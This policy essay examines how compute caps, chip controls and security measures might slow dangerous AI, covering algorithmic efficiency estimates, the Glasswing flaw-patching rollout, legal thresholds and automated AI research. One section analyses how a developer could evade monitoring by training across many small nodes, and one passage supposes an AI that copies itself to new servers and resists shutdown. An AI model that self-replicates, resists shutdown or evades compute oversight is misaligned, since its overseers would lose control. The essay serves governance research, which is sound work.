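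Chip controls are less useful if a rival can copy the finished model. Distillation, or training on another model's output, saves a developer much of the compute that the original developer spent on reinforcement learning. Companies could detect distillation more easily if they shared information about suspicious customers, and the Institute wants the government to assure them that doing so won't break antitrust law. It also expects chip controls to make distillation less effective, since a small model learns less from a large one than another large model would.

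Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model. The Institute says well-resourced state hackers can already steal them and AI companies can't prevent it. It wants the government to agree on security guidelines and build a facility that meets one of the two highest levels on a scale devised by RAND, a policy research organisation. RAND puts the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version, and says existing hardware would be enough. These estimates are for a data centre that runs models, which needs far fewer chips than one that trains them. No commercial AI data centre is close to the highest level today.

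Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect, because engineers carry them in their heads. The Institute recommends that companies divide sensitive information among their staff, improve physical surveillance, and work with intelligence agencies to track and mislead spies. Secrecy affects software progress more directly than chip controls do, but only until other developers discover the same methods themselves.

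### From a restricted model to patched software

Governments and companies can also reduce the time society needs. If defenders have prepared for a capability by the time it becomes common, there is less reason to delay it. The best-documented attempt at this began in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use such a model to repair systems before attackers used one to break into them. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited only around 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services.

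Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, explains that the company kept the model from the public because nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Some partners quickly put the model to use. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

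Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free to use and often depends on volunteers. After the model flags a possible flaw, an outside security firm may check that it is real and judge how serious it is, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent by early November went straight to the software's maintainers without this check. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and every user has to install it.

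| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The May figures are from Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on software security. The November figures are from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and include flaws found by its other models.

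In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, partly because maintainers customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. By November, that period had long passed for the flaws reported in May. Anthropic's other explanation for the slow patching, that maintainers are overloaded, has held up better. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Businesses that used a publicly available model to repair their own code did much better, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

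Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counts fewer repairs. His article *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 217 by November, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity counts ledger entries marked as fixed, whereas Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which it knows of a released patch. By either count, most of the reported flaws are still open, and neither measures how many users have installed the patches.

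More reports can also mean more work for people who are already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity.

How much time the restricted release gained depends on when attackers get an equally good model. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to have one by the end of 2026. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right, the defenders' head start was smaller from the beginning. Anthropic points to outside tests, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated attacks. It accepts that publicly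 available models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

The head start was clearly useful to organisations like Mozilla that had staff to fix their own code. In many open-source projects, the model found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. By June, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But wider access does not give volunteers more time to write patches. Paying maintainers, or giving them AI tools that produce reliable patches, would address the shortage of time more directly.

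The Institute proposes a three-year national programme to find and patch flaws in open-source code, with free compute for defenders of critical infrastructure. It would also have AI translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, with the most important libraries finished before 2030. But it estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, so defenders would face much stronger models long before the work was done.

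### Attacks that outpace defences

Software is a favourable case for defenders, because a company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but the Institute concedes that attackers have a massive advantage in biology. Attackers there mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can provide much faster than it can provide the factories and equipment that defenders lack.

The Institute proposes building the slow parts in advance. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their customers and orders. The government would spend $80 million a year on sequencing samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics to detect unknown pathogens. It would also stockpile respirators, keep factories ready to produce treatments, and test ways of cleaning indoor air, such as far-ultraviolet light. Respirators and clean air help against many pathogens, including natural ones,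 so they would be worth paying for even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. The Institute says that AI gave novices no significant help in making one in mid-2025, but that models have improved on every biology benchmark since then.

If these defences are not ready in time, the Institute would fall back on conditional pacing and move resources away from the most dangerous research. Barnett doubts that defenders could cope with some systems, such as a dangerous AI that can copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. He cites a RAND study of responses as extreme as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but even those might fail. The only dependable defence against such a system is not to train it, so governments that invest in resilience would still need to be able to stop a training run.

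### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Restricting access to a model also limits how many people can check its developer's claims. Schneier complained in June that hardly any of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it.

Anthropic replies that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Its ledger instead contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that when the company publishes the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed them. A fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real or serious. Still, partial openness has been useful, since Garrity couldn't have counted the duplicates and withdrawn findings without the published ledger.

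The same conflict arises over algorithmic secrets, because outside safety researchers can't examine methods that a company hides from China. The Institute wants companies to publish general findings about how AI improves but withhold particular breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to place staff inside the companies. Without such staff, a company could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, and nobody outside would know.

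Equipment that lets a foreign government verify what a data centre is doing may give spies another way in. The Institute therefore recommends separate pilot facilities, one designed mainly for verification and one mainly for security. This approach leaves open how a single site could provide both.

### Spending the lead on racing

A wider lead gives more time for safety only if the leader uses it to be careful. The Institute expects that companies and officials would find caution easier to justify if China were further behind, and that companies could then move compute into safety research and commercial products. But none of its recommendations would require them to do so. It wants the government to develop guidelines for that shift, but explicitly does not ask anyone to commit to following them. The leading American companies are also racing each other, and a wider lead over China would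 not reduce that pressure.

Two of the recommendations, expanding the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build, would add to the hardware available for the race. The Institute argues that a ban on data centres would also hold back useful applications of AI and weaken the American position in negotiations. Yet it reports that leading companies now use more compute to develop their next models than to serve the public. Unless that changes, much of the new capacity would speed up the research that the Institute thinks might become dangerous. Nobody could count on the lead as extra time unless it came with a limit on research inside the companies, of the kind AI Futures Project proposes.

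A supporter of the Institute's plan can answer that a country with a two-year lead can at least choose to slow down, which it could hardly do with a lead of a few weeks. Barnett's case for controlling chipmaking equipment doesn't depend on what the leader does with its advantage. He wants few factories so that inspectors can track the chips, including those that go to American companies.

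## How quickly better algorithms weaken a limit on hardware

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A limit on hardware that would stay effective for four years at the slowest rate would do so for only a little over one year at the fastest.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The lowest figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They used a formula in which a model's error falls as it gains adjustable weights and sees more text. To measure better algorithms, they added terms that make both the weights and the text more effective by a constant percentage each year. By this measure, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of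 just under 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, or from a factor of 5.3 a year down to 1.8.

The study covers only pre-training, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data. Larger models and new methods also tended to arrive together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author helped produce some of these estimates, points out that the formula also assumes every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated, or it might be faster.

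Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests that are closer to what people want from AI. Most such tests become too easy within a year or two, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had built in the same way. They had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

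Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The researchers get a factor of 4 a year using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only Llama 3.1. They are suspicious of the second result but found no strong reason to discard it. Their range across the three families is 1 to 50.

MIRI's technical governance team got a higher figure with a simpler method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher combined estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, with the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of scores, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the factor by which the compute needed for that score fell each year. The median factor was 16, and an average that gave more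 weight to the lines Scher trusted most was nearly 60.

The individual lines range from 2 times a year to 30,000. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which took a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about as capable and probably took far less. Algorithms hadn't improved that much in a week, but according to the full version of the post, on the LessWrong forum, this problem doesn't explain the overall result, because without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model the average drops only to 44 and the median stays at 16. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable, but still expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year. Scher's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

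The estimates differ partly because they count different things. MIRI's includes some of the gains from post-training. It also uses each model's score when the model reasons for as long as it can, so moving computation from training to inference looks like a saving. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on the tests.

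After reviewing these and other studies, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold is a sensible middle value, but the evidence is too weak to rule out threefold or thirtyfold.

### How long a cap would last

Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 100 times as much compute as the law allows. That factor of 100 is the safety margin. Each year of progress divides it by the yearly factor, and once it has shrunk to 1, a developer can train the dangerous model without breaking the law. The time this takes is

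years until the cap fails = ln(safety margin) / ln(yearly factor)

The same formula works for a limit on cluster size. Suppose the dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors monitor every cluster of more than 16 chips, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. If the training run can't take longer than it does now, the safety margin is 100,000 divided by 16, or 6,250.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until a cap with a margin of 100 fails | Years until 16 chips can do the work of 100,000 |
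|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The margin for the cluster is more than 60 times as large, but it lasts less than twice as long, because progress compounds. A much stricter cap therefore gains relatively little time. To make the first cap last twice as long, a government would have to raise the margin from 100 to 10,000 by lowering the limit on training runs by a factor of 100.

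Slower research would have the same effect if it halved the logarithm of the yearly factor. If the factor were 16, it would have to fall to 4, the square root of 16, and the cap would then last 3.3 years instead of 1.7. Halving the factor itself, from 16 to 8, would extend the cap's life by only a third, to 2.2 years. Whether a cap would also slow research in this way depends on how much computing power researchers need.

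A government could also lower the cap every year to preserve the margin. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall within two years to 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval. As the cap fell, more harmless projects would need permission, and inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

### Reasons the cap might last longer

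The faster rates may not apply to a model that nobody has yet trained. Developers who are catching up with a stronger model know that the goal is attainable, and they often use that model to write and select training data or for distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3% of the compute.

A cap that worked would leave developers without a stronger model to distill. As Epoch AI points out, distillation makes known capabilities cheaper but doesn't give developers capabilities beyond those of the model they learn from. A rate of 16 or 60 is therefore probably too high for a dangerous model that nobody can train yet. The higher rates would be more realistic if a company had already trained one before the cap took effect and other developers could use it, which is a good reason to set a cap early.

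It is hard to say how much longer the cap would last for this reason. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their 2025 estimate and still found a rate of 6 times a year, but companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

Progress may also be slower for small training runs, because the transformer saves less compute in small models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. They attribute most of the rest to the 2022 rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text, which also saves more compute in larger models.

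From these experiments, Epoch AI derives a rate of only 2.23 times a year for training runs of about 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a cap with a margin of 100 would last 5.7 years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure is an extrapolation across five powers of ten. It also leaves out post-training, and developers have kept improving their models over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data may explain that, and a cap on compute would not stop developers from improving their data.

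The last column of the table warrants particular caution. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their results gave no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. Their average rate implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

### Reasons it might fail sooner

Algorithms can also improve in sudden jumps, which an average rate doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Another invention that saved as much would immediately take 43% off the time a cap with a hundredfold margin would last.

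The size of the margin is also uncertain, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. If it would need 10 times the cap rather than 100, every lifetime in the first column halves, and if it would need 1,000 times the cap, they grow by half. Together with the uncertainty about algorithms, this means the cap could fail in about seven months (a margin of 10 and a rate of 60) or last more than six years (a margin of 1,000 and a rate of 3). A government that wanted to prevent a catastrophe, rather than just make one less likely, would have to plan for a lifetime near the lower end.

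### Training spread over many small sites

The calculation for clusters assumes that a developer needs all the chips in one place, but methods that require less communication between chips are making this less necessary. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse: distributed training, in which a developer uses several clusters, and decentralised training, in which a community of contributors supplies the hardware. They warn that such methods could let developers split up a computation to stay below a legal limit, and could make training harder to detect or shut down.

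Large companies have an innocent reason to spread training across sites, since it is difficult to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. Inspectors would have little trouble finding a dozen sites of that size, but a network of thousands of small ones would be much harder to find.

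Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, studied whether somebody could secretly train a frontier model on such a network. Each small cluster, or node, processes a different part of the training data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The nodes then combine these changes over the internet. Rahman, a member of MIRI's team, built a simulator based on published experiments and used it to predict how well this would work at a scale nobody has attempted.

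According to MIRI's summary of the results, an evader could exceed every compute threshold now in force or under discussion without using any node large enough to require monitoring. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP would require less than $4 billion of hardware, which is too much for a criminal gang, but a determined government could afford it. The cost could be higher, because methods that work in small experiments may work less well across thousands of sites.

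The study exposed a gap in MIRI's own draft treaty. The draft already prohibited secret networks of this kind, but it defined a monitored cluster mainly by the speed of its chips, so an evader could have avoided monitoring by putting many slow chips with large memories in each node. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. With this limit, the evader's costs nearly double and it needs five times as many nodes.

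MIRI now considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. Technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of nodes, and any technician could report the operation. Governments would also have tracked most of the chips from the beginning, and an inspection of one node might reveal its links to the others. This argument is persuasive for a model that needs as much compute as today's largest, but better algorithms would shrink the network. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, a model that needed 20,000 nodes would need only 200 after two years, and the hardware might cost tens of millions of dollars instead of billions. Far fewer people could then report the operation, and its owner would have far fewer chips to hide.

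### More computation after training

A limit on training also lets people use more compute for each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that multiplying inference compute by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 3 to 10. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more compute at inference.

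If a developer raised inference compute a hundredfold, the gain would match that from 9 to 100 times as much training. This would be a serious loss for the cap with a margin of 100. In the best case, the remaining margin would be about 11, and with algorithms improving threefold a year, the cap would last 2.2 years instead of 4.2. In the worst case, it would fail immediately. The loss is smaller at MIRI's rates of 16 and 60, which already include some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

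Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few powers of ten, and developers need a lot of research to get further. They have been doing that research, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference compute helps most when someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming.

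Heavy inference also takes a lot of compute. If each task takes 100 times as much, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks. A limit on the number of chips would therefore restrain heavy inference, although a limit on training operations would not. Even a strict limit on chips would do little to stop someone who needs only a few good answers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. In his post on catch-up progress, Scher mentions research in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks at a cost of about $24 each.

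Developers can also use inference to improve the next model. They let a model reason at length, train a new one to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through possible moves before playing, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Eventually it could play like a professional without searching.

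If this worked as well for language models, developers would run the long reasoning once, and everyone who used the new model would benefit. Ord wrote in October 2025 that there was no known case of anyone doing it successfully, and that progress might soon level off. A cap could cover this method if it counted the operations that produce the training answers. A rule that counted only the final training run would miss most of these operations.

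### How existing laws handle the erosion

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". A company may still train and sell such a model, but it takes on extra duties. Better algorithms weaken this threshold just as they would weaken a cap. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act came into force in August 2024 would have needed about 10²⁴ two years later if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and 10²³ if they became 10 times as efficient each year.

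Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for this. It requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. In six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 if algorithms improved 3-fold a year, and by a factor of 4 if they improved 16-fold. The procedure is fast enough for a duty to assess risks, provided that the Commission starts before the threshold is badly out of date, but it would be slow for a ban with a narrow margin.

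The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk for its capabilities, even if it was trained with less compute than the threshold. Ord sees this as one answer to the growth of inference, as long as regulators test models with a large inference budget. Developers are already expected to take inference into account under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Capability tests don't become outdated when algorithms improve, but officials can't test a model without access to it. On Ord's reading, the AI Act requires oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market, so a company could develop a much more capable model for its own use without coming under these rules.

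Ord also suggests two thresholds, for example 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and 10²⁴ for those trained to reason at length. This would catch some models that a single threshold misses. But officials would have to decide which models belonged in the second group, and the main attraction of a compute threshold is that it avoids such judgments.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserves its fuller duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Better algorithms will weaken the compute test but not the revenue test, because they don't reduce a company's revenue. But a company that can build equally capable models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP escapes the law whatever its revenue. Ord notes that, unlike the EU, California could not switch to a test of capability under the law as it stands.

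A law based on revenue alone would cover a large AI company whatever methods it used, including any models it kept to itself. Such a law would suit audits and proposals to slow research inside the leading companies, because those companies are few and well known. The law would need another test to exclude large businesses that don't develop advanced AI. It would also miss well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet, state programmes, and secret networks of small clusters, whose operators wouldn't report their income.

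## How much algorithmic research depends on computing power

How long a compute cap stays effective depends on how fast researchers find better algorithms. They need computing power to do this, because they have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. If useful tests take a lot of compute, the cap also slows the software progress that would otherwise make it ineffective, but if small tests are enough, researchers can carry on much as before.

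### What past inventions cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute past algorithmic innovations had taken. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the older models they were based on. For each one, he added up the floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded how many operations per second the researchers' hardware could perform. The inventors of the transformer, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in their published experiments, all on one machine with eight chips.

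The two measures can differ a lot. The developers of ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s but ran hardly any operations on it. Nine of the 36 inventions took a negligible number of operations, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model.

Among the other inventions, the number of operations grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). A dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, so researchers were also spending more.

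Barnett then calculated that researchers could still have developed about half of the inventions if a government had limited each project to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. A limit of eight H100s gives about the same result. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But if the trends continue, a typical invention in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a typical invention that requires training runs will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would obstruct more research in the future than it would have in the past.

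These figures leave out a lot of computation. Researchers mostly publish the experiments that worked, and the first paper on a method often doesn't include the larger tests that persuade a company to risk an expensive training run on it. Barnett could only study models whose developers had described their methods, so he has no data on what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind do in private. Epoch AI has since estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a public product. Barnett also left out post-training, which took much less compute than pre-training when he wrote but was already growing.

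On the other hand, researchers under a compute cap would adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones earlier and looking for different kinds of improvement. Those at the leading laboratories had plenty of compute when they made these inventions and little reason to save it. Barnett therefore describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on what they needed.

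### Gains that depend on scale

Half of the inventions may account for much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for large models became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the 2022 rule for balancing model size against training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else they measured a factor of 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the rule make up 88% of the total.

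The savings from both depend on scale. For the transformer, the numbers are:

| Point of comparison | Saving over the older LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small models, modest performance | 7.9 times |
| Small models, stricter performance | 29 times |
| Compute typical of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Compute typical of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | 352 times |

The saving grew simply because developers used the transformer in larger models. If governments froze the size of training runs, developers would keep their existing saving, but it would stop growing. If governments made everyone train much smaller models, developers would lose part of it. A developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained just 20-fold from the decade of better algorithms.

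The last row is extrapolated from small experiments, and its exact value depends heavily on how fast LSTMs improve with scale, which few people have studied. The two changes still account for most of the measured gains if the difference in that rate is 25% larger or smaller than the researchers estimate. But their study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become an important source of progress.

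Methods like this may look unremarkable in a small model, and Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that some even look harmful. They trained models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable weights, added different methods to each, and compared how many training steps each version took to match the accuracy of an unmodified model. In the table, a number above 1 means the method saved compute, and a number below 1 means it wasted some.

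| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the position of each word) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each word draws on only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

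Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute required in the smaller model but made little difference in the larger one, so a researcher who tried it only in the smaller model might have given up on it. Developers value it mainly for very long texts.

Sanderson and colleagues call the first group of methods "compute-independent" because they help at any scale. They argue that researchers could keep finding such methods even if all hardware were frozen, and that hardware controls may therefore slow progress but can't stop it. However, the combined gain from these methods fell by almost half in the larger model. The experiment covered only two model sizes, and training ended long before the models had learned all they could, so the results can't show whether the gain would keep falling.

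The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Barnett measures the compute used to invent something, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to benefit from it. Researchers could have invented the transformer under both of Barnett's caps, but the caps would have kept everyone from getting most of its benefit. Under a freeze, researchers could still find improvements like those Sanderson and colleagues tested on small models, but most of these are modest, and they overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they tested, they measured a 7.9-fold saving, compared with the 21.7-fold saving they expected from multiplying the individual gains.

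There is some evidence that many modest improvements can still add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The contest measures time, so it rewards better use of the chips as well as better algorithms. Improvements tuned to one small model may also do little for a large one.

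Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that developers may have discovered methods that favour large models because they were building large models. If compute stayed scarce for years, developers would have a reason to look for methods that favour small ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent. So the scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found probably overstates how much a long freeze would slow progress, though it may be a good guide to the first year or two.

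### A formula for research

Economists describe research with a production function, which gives the output for any combination of inputs. A simple one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here F is research output, K is the compute available for research, L is researchers' labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much compute matters. If γ is 0.5, output rises with the square root of compute, so cutting compute to a fifth makes progress about 2.2 times slower. Progress would be 1.6 times slower if γ were 0.3, and 3.1 times slower if it were 0.7.

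If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, a compute cap with a hundredfold safety margin lasts 4.2 years. Slowing that progress by a factor of 2.2 would extend this to 9.4 years.

A freeze is milder than a cut, because researchers keep the chips they have. It still slows them, because they have been relying on rapid growth. For a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, experimental compute and the efficiency of algorithms have each tripled every year. One way to explain this is that ideas get harder to find, so that researchers need three times the effort to make the same percentage improvement once algorithms are three times as efficient. If that is right and γ is 0.5, efficiency would grow as follows:

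| Years | Staff and compute keep tripling | Staff triples, compute frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 27 | 9.4 | 4.3 |

In this example, a hardware freeze makes little difference in the first year, but by the third year algorithms are only about a third as efficient as they would have been. The calculation assumes people do all the research and ignores the savings that depend on larger training runs.

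### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The Cobb-Douglas function has a fixed assumption about how easily labour can replace compute. To vary that assumption, economists use a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough clever people can make up for a lack of chips by choosing their experiments well. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra people soon have nothing useful to do because they are waiting for experiments to finish. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. With γ at 0.5, the value of σ has these effects:

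| σ | Output with a fifth of the compute | Output with 1,000 times the labour and the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 330 times |
| 1 | 45% | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | 20% | No increase |

The middle column shows that a cut in compute slows research noticeably whatever σ is. The results in the last column vary much more with σ, which matters because AI systems may soon provide an enormous amount of research labour.

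Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by buying more compute per employee, and the increase will be larger if compute can easily replace researchers. They therefore looked at how much compute per employee rose as its relative price fell.

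When they measured compute in ordinary operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. But when they measured it in experiments close to the size of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

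The two versions disagree because individual operations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. A near-frontier experiment needed so many more operations that its cost grew faster than wages. Throughout, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If operations are the relevant input, companies were switching to something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers' labor. But if the relevant input is large experiments, they were spending more on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

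Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason to favour the second version, because some methods show their full value only in large models. But Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to support either version with much confidence. They had only 27 observations and didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first result also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. With a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just inside the range for complements.

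### When AI systems do the research

The question matters more if AI systems replace human researchers. A hardware freeze would not cap the size of that workforce, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of a model, or a more capable one. The AI researchers would improve the algorithms, which would increase their own numbers. If progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, people call the result a software intelligence explosion.

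Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this is possible. The paper's 22 authors include Tom Davidson, who has done much of the work on the subject at the research group Forethought. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. At the current rate of efficiency gains, this workforce could then grow another hundredfold within months or years.

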